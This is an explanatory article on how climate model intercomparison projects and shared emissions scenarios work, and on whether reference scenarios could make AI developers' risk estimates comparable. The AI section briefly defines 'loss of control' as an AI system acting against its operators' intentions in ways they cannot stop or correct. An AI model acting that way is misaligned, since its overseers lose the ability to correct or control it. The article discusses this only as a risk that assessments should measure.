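# Model intercomparison and shared scenarios in climate science, and whether AI risk assessment could use them

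## What are a climate model, a scenario and a model comparison?

A climate model is a computer simulation of the Earth's climate. More than two dozen research centres build and run their own. Since 1989, groups of these centres have repeatedly agreed to run the same experiment with the same inputs and publish the results in a common form. Climate scientists call this a model intercomparison project. Because the inputs are the same, any difference between two results must come from the models or from chance. These comparisons now supply much of the evidence on how much the world will warm and how certain those estimates are.

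The companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to estimate the harm those systems could do, but they don't work from a common set of assumptions. Whether shared scenarios could make their estimates comparable depends on what makes climate results comparable.

### What the models compute, and why they differ

Every climate model is based on physical equations for the motion of air and water, the conservation of energy and mass, and the amount of vapour that air can hold at a given temperature. Earth system models, the most complete kind, also include living things and the carbon cycle. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for a whole planet, so modellers divide the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and give each box a single value for each variable, such as temperature, humidity or wind. A supercomputer then calculates how those values change from one short time step to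 the next, for a century or more of simulated time.

The size of a model's grid boxes limits what it can represent directly. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, put the spacing of today's grids at around a quarter of a degree, about 28 kilometres at the equator, though many groups still run coarser ones. An ordinary summer cloud is too small for such a grid to resolve. Clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat, so modellers include them through an approximate rule, called a parameterization, that estimates from the average conditions in a box how much cloud it contains and how that cloud affects radiation. Turbulence and rising columns of warm air also need parameterizations.

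Groups that share the same physics can still choose different rules for processes such as clouds, because physics and observation narrow the choice without settling it. Each rule also contains adjustable numbers that can take a range of defensible values. *Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the 2021 physical science report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research), describes how each group sets these numbers after assembling its model's components. The group adjusts them until the whole model reproduces certain features of the real climate, above all the balance between the energy that arrives from the Sun and the energy that leaves the top of the atmosphere. Groups reach that balance through different adjustments, so two models can start from the same equations and hit the same target, yet contain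 clouds that respond differently to warming.

The effect shows up in climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC judges that the true value likely lies between 2.5 and 4.0°C, but individual models span a wider range. Of the 29 groups whose tuning practice the chapter reviews, 25 reported that they do not tune their model towards any particular sensitivity, and 23 that they do not tune it to match the warming of the past century and a half. For most models, then, sensitivity is a result of how the model was built. The largest source of the spread is how models handle the interaction between clouds and aerosols, which are fine airborne particles. A difference that arises from how people built the models, and not from their inputs or from chance, is called a structural disagreement.

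### Forcings and scenarios

The inputs to a climate model are mostly forcings, which are outside influences that change the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre of the planet's surface. Added greenhouse gases are a positive forcing, which makes the planet gain energy and warm up. Dust from a large volcanic eruption is a negative forcing. The model computes how the climate responds to these forcings.

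Modellers can take past forcings from measurements and reconstructions, with some uncertainty, particularly about aerosols. Future forcings depend on what people will burn, build and farm, so running a model forward requires a scenario, which is a plausible, internally consistent description of how the future may develop. The current scenarios start from five common storylines of population, economy and technology, called the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs). A label such as SSP5-8.5 combines the fifth storyline with a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100, which is very high, while SSP1-1.9 describes a future of rapid emissions cuts.

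A climate model run on a scenario gives a conditional result rather than a forecast: if emissions follow this path, this model warms by so much. Climate scientists call such a result a "projection" and usually keep "prediction" for runs that also start from the observed state of the climate, as a weather forecast does. *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) describes the scenarios as "what-if" descriptions that carry no probabilities, and adds that this does not make them equally likely. Without probabilities, there is no basis for treating the average over several scenarios as the most probable future.

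### Where the uncertainty in a projection comes from

Projections of warming differ for three reasons: future emissions are unknown, models respond differently to the same emissions, and the climate fluctuates by itself. Because of these fluctuations, which include El Niño and slower swings in the oceans, even a perfect model could not predict the temperature of a particular decade exactly. *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) estimated how much each of the three contributes, using 15 models that had all run the same three emissions scenarios.

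Their method is simple enough to follow step by step. They fitted a smooth curve to the temperature record of each simulation and took the curve as that model's response to the forcing. The wiggles left over around the curve measure natural variability (I). The spread between the curves of different models under one scenario measures model uncertainty (M). To get scenario uncertainty (S), they averaged all the models under each scenario and measured the spread between those averages. Each spread is a variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and the total is their sum:

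T = M + I + S

The sum is approximate because the three parts are not fully independent. Models differ somewhat more from one another under high emissions than under low ones. Lehner and colleagues repeated the analysis eleven years later with newer models, and they note that a fuller statistical treatment leads to much the same conclusions.

The shares change greatly with the time horizon. In the 2009 analysis, natural variability made up 40 to 60 per cent of the uncertainty about the coming decade in most regions. Four decades ahead, differences between models were the main source of uncertainty over almost the whole globe, and they accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variance at high latitudes. By the ninth decade, the choice of scenario was the largest source over much of the world, except near the poles, where differences between models still were. Emissions take a long time to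 show their effect, so the study's three scenarios, which begin in 2000, give nearly identical temperatures until about 2025.

The newer models show the same pattern. The table gives the shares that Lehner and colleagues found for decadal temperature using 21 models from the sixth comparison round, averaged over the world map. The natural variability column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

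| Decade | Natural variability | Differences between models | Emissions scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

These percentages depend on the models and scenarios used as well as on the climate. With the previous generation of models, the scenario share was already 65 per cent by mid-century, partly because those models differed less from one another and partly because their scenarios began to diverge in 2005 rather than 2014. The order in which the sources of uncertainty become dominant is more reliable than any single percentage.

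If two groups each choose their own emissions path and one projects more mid-century warming than the other, the difference could come from the emissions, the models, or a decade that happens to be warm. A reader can't tell which from the two numbers alone. According to the IPCC, the slowest-warming simulation under SSP5-8.5 warms less by 2041–2060 than the fastest-warming simulation under SSP1-1.9. A reader who saw only those two runs would conclude that very high emissions warm the planet less than rapid cuts do.

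If both groups use the same emissions path, emissions can't explain any of the gap between their results. The gap then comes from differences between the models and from chance. Modellers remove most of the effect of chance by running one model many times from slightly different starting conditions and averaging the results. A set of runs that scientists analyse together, whether from one model or many, is called an ensemble. Averaging matters most for small regions. In one IPCC example, two runs of the same model under the same scenario differ by 1°C in average temperature for northern South America at the end of the century, solely because of natural variability.

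Lehner and colleagues used seven models, each run between 16 and 100 times, to check how much the older curve-fitting method had mistaken chance for structural disagreement. The error generally stayed below 20 per cent of the total uncertainty for global averages, but reached 50 per cent at its worst for the British Isles. Seeing where models disagree therefore requires a common scenario and sometimes more than one run from each model.

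Hawkins and Sutton separated the sources of uncertainty to show where research could reduce it. Research can improve models, but it cannot settle what people will emit, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can foresee natural swings. They calculated that cutting model uncertainty by a fifth would reduce total uncertainty about the fourth decade ahead by well over 10 per cent in many regions. They acknowledged that their 15 models were an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning the models that happened to exist. These did not cover the full range of responses consistent with the observations, so the spread between models can understate the uncertainty.

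### How the comparisons began

The first coordinated comparison of physics-based climate models was the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which started in 1989 as part of the World Climate Research Programme, an international body that coordinates climate research. Gates (1992), in *AMIP*, described its purpose as finding the systematic errors of atmospheric models under realistic conditions. Every group simulated the decade 1979–1988 using the observed monthly sea temperatures and sea ice of those years. Because these ocean conditions came from observations, errors such as too much rain in the wrong place could not come from a badly simulated ocean. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, recently used the same design, with the period extended to 2024, to compare eight climate models that learn from past weather data.

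But oceans respond to the atmosphere, so projections of future warming need models in which the two affect each other. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) began comparing such models in the mid-1990s. Eleven modelling centres took part in its first phase and 28 in its sixth, and the seventh is under way. CMIP fixes the experiments and the output format and puts the results in a public archive, so researchers who could never run such a model themselves can analyse results from dozens of them. As Dunne and colleagues point out, CMIP simulations have been central to every IPCC report since the project began. Governments therefore rely on them.

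### The matching problem in AI

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and under European and Californian rules the largest developers are now also expected to assess catastrophic risks. That work focuses mainly on misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance by breaking into a hospital's computers or making a biological weapon. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct.

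To estimate how much harm may follow from an AI system's capabilities, an assessor needs a risk model, which describes the steps from a hazard to a harm, with numbers where possible. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into mapping how harm could come about, then estimating how likely and how severe it is. The rules require risk modelling but mostly leave the method open. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it means.

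The scenario an assessor chooses can affect a risk estimate more than the AI system does. Suppose two developers assess the same system for its use in cybercrime. One assumes that amateurs make a hundred attempts a year on small firms, that the AI raises their success rate from 1 to 2 per cent, and that each success causes $1 million of damage. The extra harm is $1 million a year. The other assumes that experienced criminals make ten attempts a year on power companies, that the AI raises their success rate from 20 to 25 per cent, and that each success causes $200 million of damage. The extra harm is then $100 million a year. Neither developer has made a mistake, and the hundredfold gap comes entirely from the scenarios. If they had assessed two different systems, an outsider could easily have mistaken the gap for a difference in safety.

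Two climate groups that have each chosen their own emissions path are in the same position. In AI risk assessment, the counterpart of a shared path would be a reference scenario, a fixed description of the actor, the target, the conditions and the harm that several assessors use for their estimates. Climate modellers had considerable advantages when they adopted common experiments, including undisputed physical laws and a long record of weather to test against. Could reference scenarios for misuse and loss of control still make different AI developers' risk assessments comparable, so that any remaining differences reflect real differences in the developers' systems or judgements?

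## How does a climate model intercomparison project work?

Modelling centres take part in CMIP voluntarily. A panel of scientists publishes a protocol, the centres choose how much of it to run, and those that follow its rules can place their results in a public archive. National funders, each with their own priorities, pay for the models, staff and computer time, and Dunne and colleagues note that no structural funding supports the common work.

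### Who decides what the models run

The CMIP panel, a group of climate scientists within the World Climate Research Programme, designs and oversees a small set of compulsory experiments. The other experiments come from specialist communities, which organise their own model intercomparison projects (MIPs) on subjects such as clouds, aerosols, past climates and future emissions.

For CMIP6, these communities sent the panel their proposals, and the panel endorsed 22 projects and merged their requests into one. For CMIP7, the panel consults the research community and picks single experiments instead of endorsing whole projects. Each project runs its other experiments on its own timetable. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) count 40 such projects now working with CMIP in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*.

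Volunteers used to do nearly all of CMIP's coordination. It now has an international project office with full-time staff, and seven task teams of about a dozen people each have prepared things such as the input data, the list of requested outputs and the model documentation.

### The eight compulsory experiments

To take part in CMIP, modelling groups must run a set of experiments called the DECK, for Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima (the German word for climate). In CMIP7 the DECK has eight experiments.

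| Experiment | What the modellers do | Simulated years | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| amip | Run the atmosphere alone over the observed sea temperatures and sea ice of 1979–2021 | 43 | Errors of the atmosphere model, free of errors from a simulated ocean |
| piControl | Hold human influences at their 1850 level, and sunlight and volcanic aerosol at constant long-term averages | 400 or more | Natural variability, and any drift in the model |
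| historical | Apply the changing forcings of 1850–2021 | 172 | How well the model reproduces the observed climate |
| 1pctCO2 | Raise carbon dioxide by 1 per cent a year | 150 | Warming while carbon dioxide is still rising |
| abrupt-4xCO2 | Quadruple carbon dioxide at a stroke | 300 or more | Long-run sensitivity and the feedbacks behind it |
| piClim-control | Run the atmosphere alone with 1850 conditions and fixed sea temperatures | 30 | Baseline for the two runs below |
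| piClim-anthro | The same, with human influences at their 2021 level | 30 | Total human forcing to date |
| piClim-4xCO2 | The same, with four times the carbon dioxide | 30 | Forcing from quadrupled carbon dioxide |

A centre first has to let its model settle, which can take a long time because the deep ocean adjusts over centuries to millennia. It then starts the control run, in which external conditions stay constant, so a steady temperature trend is an artefact of the model. The quadrupling, gradual-rise and historical runs branch off from the control at year 100 or later.

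Several of the experiments only make sense together. Two models that receive the same carbon dioxide can warm by different amounts for two reasons: the gas may trap more heat in one than in the other, or one may respond more strongly to the same trapped heat. A simple energy balance separates the two:

N = F − λT

Here F is the forcing, T is the warming so far, λ is the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree of warming, and N is the imbalance that remains. The planet stops warming when N reaches zero, at T = F/λ.

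The piClim runs give F. Because the modellers hold the sea temperatures fixed, the simulated planet can hardly warm, and the difference in energy balance between the quadrupled run and its baseline is very nearly the forcing. The abrupt-4xCO2 run shows how the energy imbalance N shrinks as the warming T rises, which gives λ. If F is 8 watts per square metre and λ is 2 watts per square metre per °C, the model ends up 4°C warmer, or about 2°C for a single doubling, since each doubling adds roughly the same forcing. A model with F of 6 and λ of 1.5 also ends up 4°C warmer, but for different reasons, which would be easy to miss from the long run alone.

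In real models λ changes as the pattern of ocean warming changes, so the CMIP7 protocol recommends running this experiment for 300 years, up from 150 in earlier phases. The 1 per cent experiment is closer to real conditions than an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In it, carbon dioxide doubles after about 70 years, while the ocean is still warming in response.

The eight experiments total about 1,150 simulated years at the lengths in the table. Dunne and colleagues call the experiments mandatory, but CMIP's guidance for modelling groups says only that each model "is encouraged" to contribute them.

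### Why the compulsory set hardly changes

CMIP6 had four DECK experiments and a compulsory historical run, all of which modelling centres had already run for CMIP5. CMIP7 adds the historical run to the DECK, along with the three piClim runs that CMIP6 had strongly encouraged.

Keeping the experiments unchanged serves the same purpose as sharing them, which is to isolate differences between models. If a new generation of models warms more than the last in an unchanged experiment, the cause must be the models or, for short records, chance. If the experiment had also been redesigned, nobody could tell whether the new design was the cause. Modelling centres asked for this stability. In the CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v1 survey analysis* (2024), one respondent argued that the control and quadrupling experiments exist to track progress over time, so their set-up should stay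 as it is.

The historical run allows a less exact comparison between phases, because the input data improve from one phase to the next. CMIP7 has new reconstructions of volcanic eruptions and aerosol emissions, among other inputs, and such revisions can change a model's simulation of the past even when the model stays the same.

### Common inputs

CMIP supplies ten datasets for the historical run, covering emissions from industry, emissions from fires, land use, the concentrations of 43 greenhouse gases and ozone-depleting substances, volcanic eruptions, sunlight, ozone, nitrogen deposition, the optical properties of aerosols, and sea temperature and ice. The common historical period ends in 2021, compared with 2014 in CMIP6. It doesn't run later because estimates of aerosol emissions after 2021 are still too uncertain.

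Small mismatches in these data can distort the results. If the control run had no volcanic aerosol, the average amount in the historical run would add a cooling that the model had never adjusted to. The control run therefore uses a constant amount equal to the 1850–2021 average. Each future scenario has to continue from the historical data without a jump, so its volcanic aerosol returns to that average over nine years.

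Groups that depart from the standard data are asked to document it. CMIP7 deliberately lets each group choose whether to prescribe the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air or to prescribe emissions and let the model calculate how much the oceans and plants absorb. CMIP7 promotes the second option, which is more realistic, but models given the same emissions can then produce different concentrations. In the emissions-driven historical runs of CMIP6, simulated carbon dioxide in 2014 ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high. The results of such runs therefore reflect differences in how the models represent the carbon cycle, which prescribed concentrations would hide.

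### Common outputs and one archive

A climate model calculates far more data than anyone can store, so CMIP publishes a data request, which lists the variables that each experiment should save. About 130 core variables have top priority in every experiment. The request also has 46 packages, each with a scientific justification, a list of variables and a priority. A centre picks the packages it wants to support, and a program returns the full list of variables to save.

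The output files must also follow common rules. Each holds one variable in netCDF, a standard format for gridded scientific data, with agreed names, units and labels, so a researcher can read rainfall from every model with the same few lines of code. Modelling centres publish the files through the Earth System Grid Federation, a network of data centres.

CMIP can also enforce rules through the archive. A centre cannot publish its output there until it has registered its model and supplied a standard description of how the model works, which a human reviewer checks. The files must also pass automatic quality checks. When someone discovers an error, the centre logs it publicly, withdraws the faulty files and issues a new version. At a deadline that the IPCC sets, CMIP will preserve a snapshot of the archive for the next assessment report. Analysts also get a new tool, the Rapid Evaluation Framework,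 which automatically compares incoming results with observations.

### The Assessment Fast Track, and the complaints behind it

CMIP6 was a heavy load for the modelling centres. Each of the 22 endorsed projects had its own experiments and variables, and the combined list came across as one enormous demand. Many centres then tried to finish everything in time for the IPCC's sixth assessment. Dunne and colleagues see a deeper imbalance, in which the centres bear most of the burden while the people who analyse the results get most of the credit.

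CMIP7's answer is the Assessment Fast Track, an optional list of experiments that the next IPCC report and its users are most likely to need. The panel took them from ten specialist projects. The 2025 protocol lists 33, leaving aside the extensions of scenarios beyond 2100. They include:

- Projections under the future scenarios, and forecasts for the next ten years.
- Reruns of the past with only greenhouse gases changing, only aerosols, or only the Sun and volcanoes. Each model runs each of these at least three times, and the comparison shows how much warming each influence caused.
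- A run with constant emissions of 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century. Follow-up runs then cut emissions to zero, or take the same amount back out of the air, to show whether warming stops and whether it reverses.
- Runs in which the rise in carbon dioxide affects only the heat balance, or only plants and ocean chemistry.

The project office surveyed modelling centres about a first draft in January 2024 and received 25 responses. Every centre planned to contribute to CMIP7, but the future scenarios were the only experiments that all of them intended to run. Many still thought the list of experiments was too long. Computing power was one limit, but several comments were about the demands on staff. One respondent pointed out that the staff time an experiment requires varies from minimal to "potentially prohibitive", regardless of the number of simulated years. Others said that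 the CMIP6 data request kept changing while they were using it, and that converting output to the common format had been hard, especially for smaller centres.

Some groups also said that a deadline at the end of 2026 was too early for their new models, and a few planned to use a CMIP6-generation model instead. A tight schedule therefore makes the comparison less scientifically useful, because it partly repeats the comparison of old models. One centre called the simulation of deliberate cooling by particles in the upper atmosphere a moral hazard and leaned towards not running it, but the experiment stayed on the list.

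Centres also proposed dividing up the work. In *Fast Track v2 MODELLING analysis ANONYMISED*, a second survey, respondents suggested that projects work out how many models an experiment needs and then choose them, for instance by model family or climate sensitivity. They asked for final input data as early as possible, so that they would need only one round of runs.

CMIP7 met some of these requests. The Fast Track is optional, and the other projects no longer share its deadline. The office released the data request in November 2024 and two revisions by April 2025. The model description is deliberately short, and the centres that backed the idea thought four hours was a reasonable time to spend on it. The panel also set out the order in which to run the scenarios, starting with the highest and lowest emissions, so that groups that model regional climates, ice sheets and the effects of warming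 can start early.

But the load is still heavy. The minimum run lengths in the 2025 protocol add up to roughly 6,100 simulated years for a centre that ran the whole Fast Track, more than five times the compulsory set, although some of those years are runs without an ocean, which need less computing. The protocol, published in October 2025, still listed the ozone and nitrogen data as to be determined. In May 2026 governments had not yet agreed when the IPCC reports would appear, so the centres' deadline could still move.

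### How large CMIP6 and CMIP7 are

Dingley and colleagues expected more than 30 centres to take part in CMIP7, up from 28 in CMIP6, and to produce over five million gigabytes of data. They expected the first datasets by the summer of 2026 and recommended that centres publish most of the rest by the end of the year.

Results had begun to arrive by the autumn. On 16 November 2026 EERIE, a European project on high-resolution ocean and climate modelling, held a seminar, *All things CMIP7* (2026), on results from data already submitted to the archive "or on the way". CLIVAR, an international programme on the ocean and climate, has planned a workshop for January 2027 on whatever simulations are available by then, ahead of an IPCC deadline on 15 March. As of December 2026, the number of planned experiments is known, but not how many models will complete them.

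### AIMIP Phase 1 from start to finish

The whole procedure is easier to see in a much smaller project. AIMIP, the AI weather and climate model intercomparison project, compares models that learn the behaviour of the atmosphere from data, which can need up to a thousand times less computing than conventional models. By the mid-2020s, weather forecasters could compare learned models on a public leaderboard, but there was no agreed test for simulations of whole decades (Henn 2026, *Introducing AIMIP*). Nikolay Koldunov and Christian Lessig proposed one in late 2024.

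As in the 1989 atmospheric comparison, each model receives observed sea temperatures and sea ice. In this project, these are given month by month from October 1978 to December 2024. Because the models learn from data, the protocol also limits training to the years 1979 to 2014 of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. The models are then tested on the years 2015 to 2024.

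Another rule barred carbon dioxide as an input, because its concentration rises so steadily that a model could use it to tell the date and learn when a big El Niño occurred instead of learning what an El Niño does. Each group had to submit five runs of its model to show the effect of chance. Groups were also asked for runs with the whole ocean surface 2°C or 4°C warmer, far outside anything in the training data.

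Groups had to submit only temperature, humidity and wind at seven heights, one measure of pressure aloft, and the surface variables that a model predicts, such as air temperature and rain. They submitted monthly averages for the whole period and daily averages for its beginning and end, in CMIP's format. A typical model's full submission takes up about 190 gigabytes. The German Climate Computing Center hosts the data for anyone to download.

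Six groups entered eight models. Henn and colleagues compared them with a conventional model, GFDL-CM4 from a United States government laboratory, using its results from CMIP6. The table omits one entry, NeuralGCM, because it shares its simulated atmosphere with NeuralGCM-HRD and differs mainly in how detailed its output is.

| Model | Group | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to a warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
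| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Allen Institute for AI | Too weak | Land cools |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Too weak | Land cools |
| MD-1.5 | University of Maryland | Too weak | Land cools |
| ArchesWeather | ArchesWeather | Close to observed | Land warms, but no more than the sea |
| ArchesWeatherGen | ArchesWeather | Close to observed | Land warms, but no more than the sea |
| DLESyM | University of Washington and NVIDIA | Close to observed | Similar to the conventional model |
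| NeuralGCM-HRD | Google Research | Close to observed | Similar to the conventional model |

Based on physics and conventional models, we expect land to warm more than the sea, so cooling over land is implausible. The three models that got this wrong are the same three that missed the recent warming. Seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a user who wants projections of a warmer world would do well to check first how the models performed in the test decade.

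Most of the learned models simulated average climate with smaller errors than the conventional model, GFDL-CM4, and the best halved the error in fields such as air temperature near the surface. The comparison somewhat favours the learned models, because they trained on ERA5 and the organisers scored them against ERA5, whereas nobody had tuned the conventional model to it. The conventional run also ends in 2014, so the comparison covers only years that the learned models had trained on. Their errors mostly grew in the test decade. The learned models reproduced the effects of El Niño well, but their day-to-day weather, apart from rain, tended to vary slightly too little, typically by 2 to 10 per cent.

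The project also had problems that could arise under any common protocol. The DLESyM group entered a model trained on data up to June 2016, which included the first 18 months of the test period. Some groups reported surface pressure and others reported sea-level pressure, so their pressure errors are not comparable. The ban on using carbon dioxide as an input probably hurt ACE2.1, since a similar version of that model had captured the warming when given carbon dioxide. ACE2.1's weak trend may be due as much to the rule as to the model.

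The protocol also didn't specify what to use for sea temperature over land, where it has no value but a learned model needs a number. Some groups used a constant, which they left unchanged when the ocean warmed; DLESyM's group extended the sea temperatures across the land and warmed those as well; others merged in separate land values. Henn and colleagues suspected that this choice could explain the strange responses to a warmer ocean, but it doesn't explain them fully. ArchesWeather and cBottle both used a constant, yet land warmed in one and cooled in the other. ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM-HRD both merged in land values, and their responses also differed.

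## How are the shared climate scenarios made, and why do they carry no probabilities?

The future scenarios that CMIP's modelling centres run come from ScenarioMIP, a project that brings climate scientists together with researchers who model the economy, energy and land use. Its designers have to cover a wide range of human futures with a handful of emissions paths, because no centre has the resources to run many. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven such paths for the current round. It gives no probability for any of them, and the earlier sets had no probabilities either.

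### From SRES to the SSPs

In 2000 the IPCC published its Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES). Its roughly fifty authors wrote four storylines, which differ in whether the world becomes more globally integrated or more regional and whether people put economic growth or the environment first. Six modelling teams turned these into 40 scenarios of future emissions. The IPCC used SRES scenarios in its 2001 and 2007 reports.

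Under the SRES approach, climate modellers had to wait for the emissions scenarios, and researchers who study the effects of warming had to wait for the climate modellers. To shorten the wait, scientists started the next set with greenhouse gas concentrations. They took four concentration paths from published studies and labelled each with its approximate forcing in 2100 (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5 watts per square metre). Climate modellers could run these representative concentration pathways (RCPs) straight away, and did so for the 2013 IPCC report. But the RCPs had no common storylines, so there were no agreed population or income figures to go with the warming.

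Other researchers wrote those storylines in parallel. They are the five shared socioeconomic pathways:

- SSP1, sustainability. Countries cooperate, inequality falls, and people use less energy and fewer materials.
- SSP2, middle of the road. Present social and economic trends broadly continue.
- SSP3, regional rivalry. Nationalism returns, and countries put up trade barriers and look after their own security. Poor regions stay poor, which makes it hard for them to adapt to climate change.
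- SSP4, inequality. A rich and well-educated minority pulls away from everybody else, both within countries and between them.
- SSP5, fossil-fuelled development. Economies and technology grow fast on plentiful fossil fuel. People have the money to adapt, but emissions are very high unless policy changes course.

The storylines leave out climate policy, which modellers add separately. They use a grid with the five storylines along the top and levels of forcing down the side. To fill a cell, a team takes one storyline and tightens its climate policy, typically by raising a price on carbon, until emissions lead to the forcing in that row. Some cells stay empty, since a world that follows SSP1 would be unlikely to emit enough to reach 8.5.

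The grid lets researchers pair one climate run with several possible societies. A researcher studying heat deaths can combine the temperatures from a run at a given forcing with the population and incomes of SSP2, then with those of SSP3. Because the temperatures are the same, the difference between the two results shows how much the harm depends on the society.

This only works if the climate in a row doesn't depend on which storyline produced the emissions. In the public review of *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, the reviewer Jean-François Lamarque asked why the new design doesn't tie scenarios to particular storylines. The designers replied that this had always been the principle, and that they now found the CMIP6 labels misleading because they name the storyline. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so its warming effect doesn't depend on where people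 emit it. Storylines also differ in their regional patterns of land use and air pollution, but climate models disagree about how those patterns affect regional climate. The designers therefore expect that a different storyline with the same global emissions would give statistically indistinguishable results. That assumption is reasonable for global temperature but weaker for the rainfall of a single region, because disagreement between models about an effect doesn't show that the effect is absent.

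### One scenario from storyline to impact study

The Medium scenario for CMIP7, for example, began as a written description. ScenarioMIP met in Reading, England, in June 2023, sent a draft to an advisory group of about 80 people later that year, and opened a revised draft to public comment in May 2024. In the Medium scenario, governments keep the climate policies that were officially in force in 2025 and add no new ones. Pledges don't count unless a policy backs them, so emissions in 2030 are higher than countries have promised.

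Population and income figures come next. The Medium scenario uses those of SSP2, which researchers updated in 2024. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, reports that the new SSP2 has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than the original. Total economic output hardly changed, so the average person is poorer than in the original.

These figures then go into integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and land use. Each model uses population, incomes, technology costs and policies to calculate how much energy people use, which fuels supply it and how much land farming takes up, and then adds up the resulting emissions. Teams build these models differently, so two models can produce different emissions from the same storyline. ScenarioMIP asked for more than one version of each scenario, and seven teams took part.

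The organisers then pick one version, the "marker", for all the climate models to use. A marker has to match the written description closely. The organisers discussed their choices with representatives of the CMIP panel and likely users. The marker for the Medium scenario comes from IMAGE, a model run by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. In this marker, the world emits about 2,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100.

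Using a single marker for each scenario gives every climate model the same input, but it hides how much the integrated assessment models' results differ. According to the data record *ScenarioMIP-CMIP7 IAM quantification* (2026), each of the seven markers comes from a different model. The gap between the Medium and High scenarios is therefore partly due to differences between the Dutch and American models that produced them. Researchers will be able to estimate how much of the gap this explains when the teams publish the versions that the organisers did not choose.

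An integrated assessment model never reproduces recent emissions exactly, so analysts shift each marker's path to match the historical record in 2023. The correction usually fades over the following decades. Analysts also fill in emissions of gases that a model doesn't cover. The teams kept 2024 and 2025 close to current trends, so the seven scenarios begin to separate only in 2026.

Climate modelling centres then simulate the Medium scenario from 2025 to 2150. Nobody has yet made the detailed population and income projections that the integrated assessment models would need after 2100, so ScenarioMIP extends the emissions by simple rules. In the Medium extension, carbon dioxide emissions fall to net zero by 2250, when removals from the air balance the remaining emissions. ScenarioMIP encourages each centre to run a scenario at least five times to show the effect of chance.

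The first centres started running the scenarios in spring 2026. A full climate model takes months to produce results, so Hausfather made an early estimate with FaIR, a much simpler model that calculates global temperature. He used 841 versions of it, chosen to be consistent with past warming and with the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity. For the Medium scenario, the median result was 2.9°C of warming in 2100 compared with 1850–1900, and 90 per cent of the results were between 2.2 and 3.9°C.

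The last users are researchers who study the effects of climate change on harvests, floods, health and other areas. They combine the climate results with the population and income figures. The integrated assessment teams leave climate damage out of the scenarios, because otherwise an impact study would subtract damage that the income figures already included. As a result, the Medium world warms by almost 3°C with no harm to its economy. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that they judge the scenarios plausible on the assumption of no climate impacts, and that this assumption matters most for the highest scenarios.

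The process is slow. CMIP6 took from 2015 to 2020 to get from the scenario data to the final climate runs, and by then five of the projected years had already passed. Impact studies came later still, so the impacts part of the IPCC report could make only limited use of the new scenarios. The CMIP7 schedule is shorter, but the designers acknowledge that it again leaves little time for impact research.

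### The seven scenarios for CMIP7

The scenarios take their names from their emissions. The design criteria in the table come from Van Vuuren and colleagues, and the last two columns are Hausfather's calculations for the markers. The warming figures are the middle FaIR estimates, each with the range that contains 90 per cent of the results.

| Scenario | Design criterion | Storyline and marker model | CO2 emitted 2024–2100, billion tonnes | Warming in 2100 |
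|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Emissions as high as plausible after governments roll back climate policy | SSP3, GCAM | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High emissions until the second half of the century, then a rapid fall to net zero CO2 in 2100 | SSP5, WITCH | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | SSP2, IMAGE | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium emissions until 2040, then a gradual fall to net zero CO2 in 2100 | SSP2, COFFEE | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
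| Low | Warming likely to stay below 2°C, without a return to 1.5°C before 2100 | SSP2, MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Very Low | Warming of 1.5°C in 2100, after going over it by as little as plausible | SSP1, REMIND-MAgPIE | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming of 1.5°C in 2100, after going further over it than in Very Low | SSP2, AIM | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |

The High scenario has much lower emissions than its predecessor, SSP5-8.5, because the designers no longer consider emissions that high plausible. Every scenario now exceeds 1.5°C of warming, and PBL's *New Global Climate Scenarios* puts the excess at 0.2 to 0.3°C or more even for the most optimistic ones. The designers also dropped the "baseline" scenarios, in which no government had any climate policy.

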